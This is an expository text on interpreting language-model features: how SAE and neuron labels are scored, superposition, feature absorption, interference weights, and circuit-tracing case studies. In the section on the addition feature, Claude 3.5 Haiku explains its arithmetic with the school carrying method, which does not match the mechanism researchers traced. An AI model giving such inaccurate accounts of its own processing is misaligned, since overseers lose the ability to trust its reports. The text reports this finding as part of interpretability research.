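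A label can be accurate for a single feature and still mislead. One feature in this SAE fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". A second feature fired only on "state", and its label, "references to 'state'", was correct. Comparing the two features suggests something the label alone does not, which is that the second may cover a word missing from the first one's spelling pattern. If so, a high attribution score for the "state" feature on a task unrelated to states would be much less surprising.

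### Bad labels and bad features

When a label doesn't match its feature, the problem may be in the label or in the feature. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures to help determine which.

- Clarity: a language model writes passages that fit the label, and the measure is how reliably these activate the feature more strongly than random passages do.
- Responsiveness: a language model picks out real passages that fit the label, and the measure is how reliably they activate the feature more strongly than real passages that don't fit.
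- Purity: the measure is how far the feature's strong activations are confined to passages that fit the label.
- Faithfulness: researchers change the feature's activation while the model writes, and the measure is how much more often the text contains the concept in the label.

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. If P is the probability that a fitting passage activates the feature more strongly than a non-fitting one, the score is |2P − 1|, so 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. For faithfulness, let R₀ be the share of texts that contain the concept when the feature is off, and R the highest share that any setting of the feature achieves. The score is then

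(R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

or zero if R is below R₀. If the concept appears in 10% of texts with the feature off and in 28% at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.2.

Different combinations of scores indicate different faults. One SAE feature fires on the idiom "under someone's belt", as in "experience under her belt", but its label was "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the real passages that activated the feature did mention belts. Clarity was low because a language model asked to write about belts doesn't usually produce that idiom. A better label would fix this. Another feature's label described its main concept, but purity was low because the feature also fired strongly on other things. That feature is polysemantic, so no short label would have fixed the problem.

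Puri and colleagues also tested Choi and colleagues' labels for 1,000 neurons from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model used in the decimals experiment. Many of the labels had high correlation scores but low purity, so a neuron labeled "Bible verses" could have an excellent score and still have many strong activations unrelated to the Bible. The 10% of labels with the highest correlation scores were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Puri and colleagues suggest this is because Choi and colleagues trained their describing model on labels selected for high correlation scores.

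Using one labelling method throughout, they then compared neurons with SAE features in layer 20 of the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

SAE features are purer, as intended, but harder to label precisely. Some are so specific that text written from a nearly correct label fails to activate them. The problem was worse in larger dictionaries, with average clarity falling from 0.57 to 0.46 when the number of features quadrupled.

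A feature that responds to several things can be given several labels. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sorts them by meaning into five clusters, and has a language model label each cluster separately. If the five labels are similar, the feature probably has one meaning. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had marked as possibly having a single meaning received labels about quantities, personal experiences and the words "a" and "an".

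The test of these labels resembles clarity, but its score is P itself, so 0.5 is chance. On GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five labels averaged 0.85, against 0.64 for OpenAI's single labels. That comparison favors the new method, because the best of five attempts will usually beat one attempt even if all of them are guesses. As a control, the researchers also shuffled the labels among neurons. The best of five shuffled labels still scored 0.65, while the average was 0.52. Against these baselines, the best label's advantage is about 0.20 and the single label's is about 0.12, so the new method is still better, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

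The method didn't help with SAE features. On Gemma's SAE features, its best label averaged 0.54, slightly below the 0.58 for single labels of the kind Gur-Arieh and colleagues produce. This is probably because the test, like clarity, depends on text written from the label, and SAE features often need very exact wording. For neurons, having several labels would change how one reads an attribution list. With a "Bible verses" neuron, it would help to ask which of its five clusters the decimals prompt most resembles.

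### What triggers a feature and what it promotes

In the table, faithfulness was 0.16 for SAE features and 0.01 for neurons, so changing a neuron almost never made the model write about the concept in its label. This is partly because a single neuron is usually too weak to redirect a whole text. The measure also counts only increases, so a feature that suppresses a concept scores zero.

Summarizing the passages better barely improves the faithfulness of the labels. When Puri and colleagues replaced a small describing model, Llama-3.2-3B, with the much stronger GPT-4o, the purity of the SAE labels rose from 0.61 to 0.73, but their faithfulness rose only from 0.15 to 0.17. Giving the describing model 50 passages instead of five left faithfulness unchanged. This makes sense if the passages don't contain the missing information.

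Huang and colleagues had found the same gap in OpenAI's neuron labels. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", and replaced the activations of chosen neurons with their values from a prompt about the year 2000. If those neurons carried the year, the answer should change to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen for their labels had no more effect than random ones. Neurons chosen for labels about numbers had somewhat more effect than random ones, but neurons chosen for their measured activity on the relevant words had far more.

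The Transluce result shows that labels can sometimes be used to find neurons that matter. But choosing neurons by their activity on the decimals questions, instead of by their labels, might well have produced a more influential set. Huang and colleagues also point out that two neurons labeled "numerical values" could do different jobs, one detecting a number in an early layer and the other comparing two numbers in a middle layer.

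The difference between trigger and effect varies from feature to feature, and Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured it with two scores. For each SAE feature they list the 20 tokens that its direction most promotes when passed straight to the model's output layer, a calculation known as the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and take the token from the list that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary contains V tokens, they calculate

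(1 − r/V) × p

The output score is the increase in this quantity over its value without amplification.

Two features in Gemma-2 show the contrast. Each has a short, clear list of promoted tokens, with forms of "primary" for one and forms of "hair" for the other. The "primary" feature, in layer 8, has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It fires on the word "primary", but amplifying it doesn't make the model write "primary". At high strength, the model repeats "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". The "hair" feature, in layer 22, has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately produces fluent sentences about hair, but hair words aren't its strongest triggers, so a label based on those triggers would probably name something else, perhaps a context in which hair tends to come up next.

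Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models and found a consistent pattern. Features in the first half of the network tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern is reversed, and in between, both scores are low. A label based on what triggers a feature is therefore most informative for early features and least informative for late ones, where it can look irrelevant because the feature promotes a word that hasn't appeared yet.

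These scores matter for steering, which means amplifying a feature to push a model's writing towards a concept. After features with low output scores were removed, the rest produced about twice as many of the intended tokens. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found, across several methods and tasks, that choosing features only by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour was not the best way to steer.

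A feature with a low output score can still influence what the model writes. The "primary" feature clearly did, but it acted through later layers, affecting them much as a different input word would. Most features that bear on a comparison of decimals might well work indirectly like this, in which case neither their triggers nor the tokens they directly promote would show how they contribute to the comparison.

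### Labels written from outputs

If labels omit a feature's effects because the describing model's input doesn't include them, one can add them to the input. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, whose "trade war" feature appeared earlier, tried two ways. One uses the logit lens to find the 50 tokens that the feature most promotes and the 50 it most suppresses. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and finds the tokens whose logits change most. They then gave the describing model those tokens. Both methods take much less compute than searching a large corpus for passages that activate the feature.

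The researchers evaluated the labels with one test for what triggers a feature and one for its effects. In the trigger test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passes if the first group has the higher average activation. In the effect test, the researchers amplify the feature while the model writes, then do the same with two random features. Another language model then picks which of the three sets of texts matches the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

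Labels based on triggers scored best on the trigger test, and labels based on outputs scored best on the effect test, often by 15–30 percentage points. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested the Transluce labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which described triggers better than any others but described effects less well than the output-based labels. The label "Bible verses" comes from this set, so there is more reason to trust it about what activates the neuron than about how the neuron affects the answer.

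Giving the describing model both kinds of evidence generally worked best. On Gemma-2, the combined labels beat the best single method by 6–10% on both tests. Labels based only on outputs have the opposite weakness to ordinary labels. Puri and colleagues found that, of the four kinds of labels they compared, logit lens labels had the highest faithfulness (0.29) but the lowest clarity (0.38).

Even when the describing model is shown a feature's effects, it gets limited information. Amplifying a feature on random prompts, or listing the tokens it directly promotes, shows only its general tendency. A feature that helps order two numbers might promote "9.8" on one prompt and "9.11" on another, so its average effect on the vocabulary could be close to zero.

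### Reading a feature from its weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, dispense with both passages and describing models. They look at how a feature's weights line up with the rest of the network. Besides its direction in the dictionary, called the decoder vector, each SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires by its overlap with the model's current activations. Liu and Deng compare both vectors with the model's own vectors for tokens:

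reading score for token t = encoder vector · input vector of t

writing score for token t = normalised decoder vector · output vector of t

A high reading score means the token tends to make the feature fire, and a high writing score means the feature makes the token more likely as the next word. For example, the ten tokens with the highest writing scores for one feature in Gemma-2-9B all relate to cold, including "ice", "frozen" and "refrigeration".

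A feature counts as semantic if its top tokens pass three tests: the top ten have similar spellings, the model represents those ten with similar vectors, and the scores of the top 100 are concentrated on a few tokens. Using writing scores, 24% of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% of those in Gemma-2-9B pass all three, averaged over layers.

The share of features that pass depends heavily on the cutoffs, so these percentages don't show that three quarters of features are meaningless. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model. With looser cutoffs at the 25th percentile, about half the features pass, and with stricter ones at the 75th, about a tenth do. The spelling test also favours variants of one word, so a feature that promotes "red", "green" and "blue" could fail even though a person would see the connection at once. A language model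 that judged the token lists agreed well with the classification, but its sample included only features that passed or failed all three tests, not the more difficult cases that passed one or two.

The trend across layers is less sensitive to the cutoffs. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early features pass on their writing scores, but over half of those in the final layer do. The trend reverses for reading scores, where many features pass in the first layers and hardly any pass after the first third. This agrees with the pattern Arad and colleagues found by amplifying features in Gemma. It also suggests that the lists of promoted tokens on many feature pages are of little use for early features in Llama.

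To check that these scores reflect real effects, Liu and Deng zeroed up to 100 semantic features in each of 16 layers across Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested each feature on a prompt that strongly activates it and measured the change in the logit of the token it most promotes. As a control, they zeroed a non-semantic feature from the same layer that fires at the same position and has a decoder vector of nearly the same length. The median change was 0.8–7.1 for semantic features, depending on the layer, and 0.02–0.13 for the controls. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs.

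This test favours the semantic feature because the token was chosen to suit it. But semantic features also had a much larger effect when measured across all the model's next-token probabilities. A more serious weakness is that the controls weren't matched for activation strength. Each semantic feature was at its peak on the prompt, while its control only had to be active, so some of the difference may come from removing a larger activation.

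The most useful part of this work for puzzling labels concerns attention. In an attention head, each token position has a query, which determines what it looks for at earlier positions, and a key, which determines how strongly other positions attend to it. Since a feature adds its decoder vector to the activations that the next layer reads, it can alter both. For feature i acting through the query and feature j acting through the key, Liu and Deng calculate

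sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where qᵢ and kⱼ are the two decoder vectors after the head's query and key transformations, and d is the length of the resulting vectors. A high value means that a position where feature i is active will tend to attend to a position where feature j is active.

They then simulate a competition in which every feature in the dictionary acts as a possible key. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, it directs more than 95% of its attention to just ten others. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of features are query specialists, compared with 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. A key hub receives, on average, more than a quarter of the attention of the ten features that attend to it most. Key hubs are much rarer, at 6% of features in Gemma-2-9B and under 1% in Llama. Only a small part of the dictionary is active on a real prompt, so these figures describe which attention patterns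 the weights make possible, not how often those patterns occur.

Ablation gives some evidence that query specialists and key hubs affect attention in the predicted heads. Zeroing a query specialist changed the head's attention pattern more than zeroing its matched control in 93–100% of pairs, typically by a factor of about 100. For key hubs, this held in 88–98% of pairs, but the absolute effect was small, usually around 0.1 percentage points of attention averaged over later positions. These controls weren't matched for activation strength either, which weakens the evidence.

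In Gemma, the features most involved in attention tend to be those that fail the semantic test. In Llama's early layers, features that detect input tokens can be more involved in attention than other features. A feature involved in attention could respond to verse citations and, when active, make later positions attend to the number after the separator. On the decimals prompt, it would help bring "8" and "11" to the position where the model compares them. The label "Bible verses" would correctly describe the feature's most obvious trigger, but neither that label nor a list of promoted tokens would show how it helps with the task.

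## Units that respond to several unrelated concepts

A label can be accurate and still name only one of the concepts that make a feature fire. A neuron that responds strongly to Bible verses and weakly to some kinds of number would be labeled "Bible verses", but on the decimals prompt it would be firing because of the numbers. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition.

### How superposition works

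Elhage and colleagues start from the idea that each concept has its own direction in a layer's activation space. When several concepts are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its concept's strength. A later layer can read a concept's strength by taking the dot product of the vector with that concept's direction.

If the directions are all at right angles, the readouts don't affect each other, but a layer with n dimensions can hold only n such directions. The number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore store far more than n concepts if small errors in the readouts do little harm.

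To see when training produces this arrangement, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of concept strengths, x, into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of concept i, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With two dimensions and five concepts of differing importance, the number of concepts the network stored depended on how rare they were. When all five were usually present, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the two concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more concepts than they had dimensions.

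### Three concepts in two dimensions

For three equally important and equally rare concepts in two dimensions, the best arrangement in superposition is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (0, 1), B = (√3/2, −1/2), C = (−√3/2, −1/2)

The overlap between any two of them is cos 120° = −1/2. If the concepts have strengths a, b and c, the readout of A is

a − (b + c)/2

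and the other two readouts follow the same pattern.

| True strengths (a, b, c) | Readouts | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0, −0.3) | (0.3, 0, 0) |

When only A is present, it adds −0.5 to the readouts of B and C. The ReLU sets both to zero, so the network makes no error. When A and B are both present, each halves the other's readout, and when all three are present at full strength, they cancel out.

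Sparsity makes this tolerable because the errors occur only when concepts coincide. If each of three concepts is independently present 5% of the time, two or more coincide in only about 5% of the cases where any is present. If each is present half the time, two or more coincide in 57% of those cases, and the network would perform better if it dropped one of the concepts.

The leaks in the triangle are all negative, so the ReLU can remove them. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of +0.31. Suppose a neuron's axis lies along one of these five directions, and that direction represents Bible verses. The neuron fires at 1 for a verse and at 0.31 for either neighbouring concept. The passages that activate it most strongly will all be verses, so "Bible verses" is the right label for its main trigger, but on some inputs it will fire because of a neighbouring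 concept.

The neighbours may have nothing to do with the Bible. Elhage and colleagues found that in their toy networks, concepts that occur together tended to have perpendicular directions, while concepts that never do tended to have opposite ones. Overlap does the least harm between concepts that rarely occur together, which may be why the mixtures in real neurons often look arbitrary. They caution that it is very unclear how much of the toy model's behaviour carries over to real networks.

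### Three explanations for the same display

Suppose that a neuron labelled "Bible verses" scores high on the decimals prompt, and that it also turns out to fire on text with no biblical content. At least three explanations would fit:

- **Two functions.** Later layers use the neuron's firing both for scripture and for comparing numbers. The label describes one of these jobs and omits the other.
- **Interference.** The digits activate some other concept whose direction overlaps with the neuron's, so the neuron fires a little. That firing has no function in the comparison.
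- **One broad concept.** The neuron has one meaning, such as two numbers with a separator between them, and the label is too narrow.

Ablation on a single prompt doesn't distinguish a function from a leak, because a leak can also affect the output. If the neuron fires at 0.31 through interference, and each unit of firing adds 2 to the logit of "9.11", then zeroing the neuron lowers that logit by 0.62. The score correctly reflects this effect, but the effect doesn't help the model. The difference shows up over many inputs, since a function should improve the model's predictions on average.

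Different effects on different prompts also don't show that a feature has two functions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same SAE features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the changes in the logits. Few features had a consistent effect. Effects varied most for features involved in copying an item or applying a rule from the prompt, as one would expect if such a feature has the single function of helping to output whatever the prompt supplies.

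### What SAEs can recover

Researchers developed SAEs to undo superposition by giving each concept its own entry in a larger dictionary. For the triangle, a dictionary with the three entries A, B and C identifies the concept perfectly whenever only one is present. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves under simplified assumptions that this kind of dictionary minimises the SAE's reconstruction error. It also shows that the dictionary recovers the concepts' true strengths in general only if the concepts are so sparse that they almost never occur together.

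The last row of the table is their example. All three concepts are present, but the SAE shows only A, at less than half its true strength. An attribution list built from this SAE would omit B and C.

No method could fully repair this loss. The three directions add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves the activation vector unchanged, and (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) gives the same vector as (0.4, 0.2, 0). A method that searched for the sparsest exact sum would choose (0.4, 0.2, 0), which is closer to the truth than the SAE's (0.3, 0, 0). *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar general point, that the nearly linear encoder in a standard SAE seems too simple to find the solutions that have theoretical guarantees. Those guarantees also require the dictionary to meet certain conditions, such as no two directions being too similar, and it is poorly understood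 whether trained SAEs meet them.

*Complete or Sparse* (2026) offers a more encouraging result, proving that sparse coding can recover single concepts from polysemantic neurons if the concepts are sparse and the layer has enough capacity. Recovery generally fails if capacity is too low. This helps explain why SAEs work as well as they do, but it doesn't show whether a particular SAE feature represents a single concept.

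### Feature splitting and feature absorption

SAEs can also divide or combine concepts in ways unrelated to superposition in the model. In feature splitting, one concept is spread across several features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature in Gemma-2-2B for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". They regard this as fairly harmless because both features are easy to recognise, but it divides the influence of "starts with L" between two lines of an attribution list.

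Feature absorption is harder to spot. Chanin and colleagues gave the model prompts asking for the first letter of a word. One SAE feature in layer 3 fired on most words beginning with "s", but not on "short". A different feature, which responds to variants of "short", fired on that word instead, and zeroing it had by far the largest effect on the answer.

The "short" feature carried the spelling information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with that of a "starts with S" probe, only about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the feature and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared.

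"Short" correctly describes what triggers this feature, but the label could still seem irrelevant in a list of features for a spelling task, especially if the reader took it to refer to length. The reader would expect to see "starts with S", but that feature would be missing because it didn't fire.

Absorption happens because SAE training penalises the total activation of its features. Whenever "short" is present, "starts with S" is too. If the two concepts have perpendicular directions of length one, representing them with separate features takes two activations totalling 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with an activation of about 1.41 (√2). The SAE can therefore reduce the penalty by merging both concepts into the "short" feature and switching off the general "starts with S" feature for that word.

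Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four perpendicular concepts in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only alongside another. With so few concepts, there was no superposition, so the mixing came entirely from the SAE. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries.

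In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), researchers had a Claude model rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to a concept, and found that the matching feature didn't fire on some of the relevant ones. They also found some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic. So if a feature with a relevant-seeming label is missing from an attribution list, that is weak evidence that the model didn't use the concept.

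### Which concepts SAEs combine

Several 2026 papers work out when an SAE does better by mixing concepts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which the general feature narrows. For example, a "starts with S" feature comes to represent only the S-words that don't have their own features.

Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyses a collapse in the other direction, where one shared feature for fruit replaces separate features for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose that k of the specific concepts are present, that each active feature incurs a penalty λ, and that ignoring what is distinctive about one concept adds an error of α². A single shared feature then costs λ + kα², while k separate features cost kλ. The shared feature is cheaper when

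λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two concepts and 0.33 for four. Such a shared feature represents a broad concept, so a label based on a few passages about apples would be too narrow.

Concepts need not form a hierarchy to end up in the same feature. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, consider an SAE with room for only two features and three concepts to cover. Replacing a pure feature for concept j with a joint feature for i and j reduces the error whenever

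P(i and j together) > P(j without i)

If most of the chapter-and-verse notation in the training text appears in scripture, a single feature for both the notation and the scripture can be the best choice. If that feature then fired on similar notation elsewhere, it would add a biblical direction to text unrelated to the Bible. The proof depends on strong simplifications, such as assuming that concepts are perpendicular and either fully present or absent. It therefore explains why mixing can be optimal but doesn't predict how much occurs in a real SAE.

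This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in Elhage and colleagues' networks, where concepts that rarely occur together share a dimension. If both results hold in language models, an SAE feature's hidden second meaning is likely to be something that often occurs with the labeled concept, whereas a neuron's could be almost anything.

Automatic label scores may not reveal that a unit mixes unrelated concepts. In theory, the best attainable SAE should stay as pure or become purer as it is allowed more active features and more error. Mencattini and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs trained on Gemma activations and found that one widely used label score ranked them opposite to this prediction in 89% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random score. This evidence is indirect because the theory concerns optimal SAEs, while the study compared ordinary trained ones.

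### Small circuits of polysemantic neurons

A circuit is a set of neurons or features that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. In a paper for ICML 2026, Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be about as small as circuits made of SAE features. Many researchers, however, have assumed that neurons respond to too many unrelated concepts to be useful for tracing a computation.

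They used the subject–verb agreement task from Marks and colleagues' work, in which the model has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". After ranking neurons by attribution score, they kept the top ones and set all the others to their average values. If m is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs, the circuit's faithfulness is

(m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m for the full model − m with everything ablated)

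A perfect circuit scores 1. The reverse test ablates only the circuit, which should destroy the preference for the right verb. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, counting a neuron separately at each token position.

Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs over neurons for two reasons. First, they used the MLP's output, which adds together the contributions of all its neurons. Switching to the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they used integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by using RelP instead, which takes gradients through a simplified copy of the model with its nonlinear steps held fixed.

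A neuron in a small circuit can still respond to several concepts. A neuron that responds to five concepts could belong to five small circuits, each for a different task, and its label might fit only one of them. Small circuits make neurons a reasonable choice for locating a computation, and neurons avoid the reconstruction error, splitting and absorption of SAEs. But small circuits are no reason to trust neurons' labels more, and Puri and colleagues found in their tests that neurons were less pure than SAE features.

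In the Dallas example from the same paper, one neuron had a label about the word "is" in connection with state capitals. Adjusting this neuron alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions tested, so the label was a good guide. Another neuron, one of a group of three that promote "Austin", has the label "words ending in 'un'". Adjusting the whole group changed the answer as expected, but that doesn't establish what this neuron contributes by itself. It could be polysemantic, or its label could be poor.

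### Interference weights

Superposition also affects the connections between features. The direct connection from one feature to a later one depends on the overlap between the direction the first adds to the residual stream and the direction the second responds to. When a model represents many concepts in few dimensions, most of these overlaps are not zero, so features with no functional relationship are still connected. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these connections interference weights.

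The triangle gives a simple case. Suppose the network's only job is to pass each concept through unchanged. The ideal weights would be 1 from each concept to itself and 0 everywhere else, but the actual weights, WᵀW, are

| | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The six negative weights in this table have no function. They exist only because two dimensions can't hold three perpendicular directions, but a reader could mistake them for evidence that the network uses A to suppress B.

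Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a larger toy network, with 100 concepts in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The functional weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated network, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not have removed the interference.

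An informal note suggests two ways to define an interference weight. One compares the actual weight with the weight an ideal model without superposition would have. The other removes the weight and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. Both take a lot of computation in a large model, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. The note includes a request that readers treat all its claims with low confidence.

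A year later, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) found such weights in a trained one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. The model could complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affected the output, it made the prediction worse.

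The "utions" weight was large but had little influence, because other parts of the model nearly always overrode it. Its measured effect on the output was about a thousand times smaller than the effect of the most influential weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues removed the least influential 70% of all such weights, the model's prediction loss of about 3.3 nats rose by only about 0.01 nats. The lists of promoted tokens on feature pages come from weights of this kind, so an absurd entry near the top of a list may have no function and almost no effect.

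Attribution scores are less affected by this problem because they account for how active the feature is and how the output responds. In each group of weights that Turner and colleagues sampled, the most influential helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. If larger models are similar, interference probably doesn't explain why a feature ranks high across many prompts, but it could still explain a high score on a single prompt.

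The Transluce result isn't enough to classify the influence of the "Bible verses" neurons as interference. Turner and colleagues average a weight's effect over the whole training text, and neurons that hurt the model's comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 may well be useful on other text.

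## Features shared by many tasks: arithmetic, syntax, copying and confidence

Some features seem to respond to unrelated things because they perform one operation that many kinds of text require. Top-activating passages show where the operation is common, so a label based on them may name the kind of text rather than the operation. The clearest known example is a feature that helps add numbers and also fires in journal citations.

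### An addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It uses the method of Ameisen et al., which takes features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. The transcoder reads the input to each MLP and predicts the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. Researchers can then replace the model's neurons with the transcoder's features, 30 million in this case, and trace how one feature influences the next.

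Lindsey and colleagues studied what the features did in arithmetic by running 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activation on the equals sign. One feature fired when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the model works along two paths at once.

- The approximate path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60, and activates a feature for sums near 92.
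- The exact path handles only the last digit. The 6+9 feature activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

Together the paths give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. The 6+9 feature acts like one entry in a memorised addition table. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, so its explanation would not have helped anyone interpret the feature.

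The same feature fires in text that doesn't look like arithmetic at all.

| Text | What the model has to predict | The sum involved |
|---|---|---|
| Table of astronomical measurements | The minute at which a period ends, if it began at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38–39 minutes | 6 + 39 = 45 |
| Column of monthly costs | The cost after $26,880, when costs rise by about $9,000 a month | 26 + 9 = 35, in thousands |
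| Citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* | The year of publication | 36 + 1959 = 1995 |

The year in the citation can be found by addition because *Polymer* began in 1960. If volume 1 appeared that year and a new volume followed each year, the year is the volume number plus 1959. For volume 36, the final digits 6 and 9 add to 15, so the year ends in 5. On this citation, Lindsey and colleagues found five features they recognised from plain addition. These combined with two groups of features for journals, one for those founded around 1960 and one for those founded in years ending in 0.

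Citations like this are fairly common among the passages that activate the feature. A describing model given mostly these passages might well label it "journal citations", which would seem irrelevant at the top of a list of features for 36+59. The attribution score would be correct and the label would accurately describe the passages, but it would omit the operation they have in common.

### Interventions on the addition feature

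Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing features while the model completed the citation. Inhibiting the 6+9 feature had only a weak direct effect on the output (the effect that doesn't pass through later features). The indirect effect was much stronger, as the later features for the sum and the output changed enough to alter the predicted year. This would have been hard to predict from a list of the tokens that the 6+9 feature directly promotes.

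They then replaced the 6+9 feature with the corresponding feature for two numbers ending in 9. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the year should then end in 8, and the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature contributes to the addition. If it only recognised citations, replacing it might have disrupted the prediction, but we would have no reason to expect the last digit to become 8.

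This result comes from one swap on one citation. Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from cases where the method worked, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also don't explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition. The example shows that a feature with seemingly unrelated triggers can perform the same operation in each case, but not how often this happens.

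The effect of an addition feature can also depend on where the sum comes in a calculation. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards "9", which would be wrong. But when features that respond to the type of expression are also active, the 4 + 5 features also trigger the steps that use 9 to reach 27. A reader who saw only the first effect would conclude that the 4 + 5 features were a source of error. The evidence for this explanation is the pattern of influences between features, which Lindsey and colleagues call suggestive.

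The model also uses the same group of antonym features when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited these features and activated synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. The synonym features needed about four times their normal activation to change the answer, which suggests they are only part of the mechanism.

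The list of influential features also varied by language, even when the operation was the same. Of the 27 features in the groups shared across languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten had enough influence to appear in all three simplified graphs.

### Proposed operations that lack a test

Explaining a feature with an abstract operation can make almost any label seem relevant, so the operation needs its own evidence. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, for example, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should continue with a number greater than 11.

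One feature ranked sixth of 146 for its influence on the answer "20". When the starting year was odd, it promoted even numbers and suppressed odd ones. But it fired most strongly on words such as "and" in "pros and cons" and "or" in "right or wrong". A label like "contrasting pairs" would describe those passages well but seem irrelevant to a question about dates.

Goodfire proposes that the feature represents opposition in general, with odd and even as one example. The evidence also fits a polysemantic feature that responds to contrasting phrases and, separately, to odd numbers. The researchers calculated which numbers the feature directly promotes, but did not run an intervention like the swap from 1995 to 1998. Even if the feature does represent opposition in general, whether a number is even has no bearing on whether it is greater than 11.

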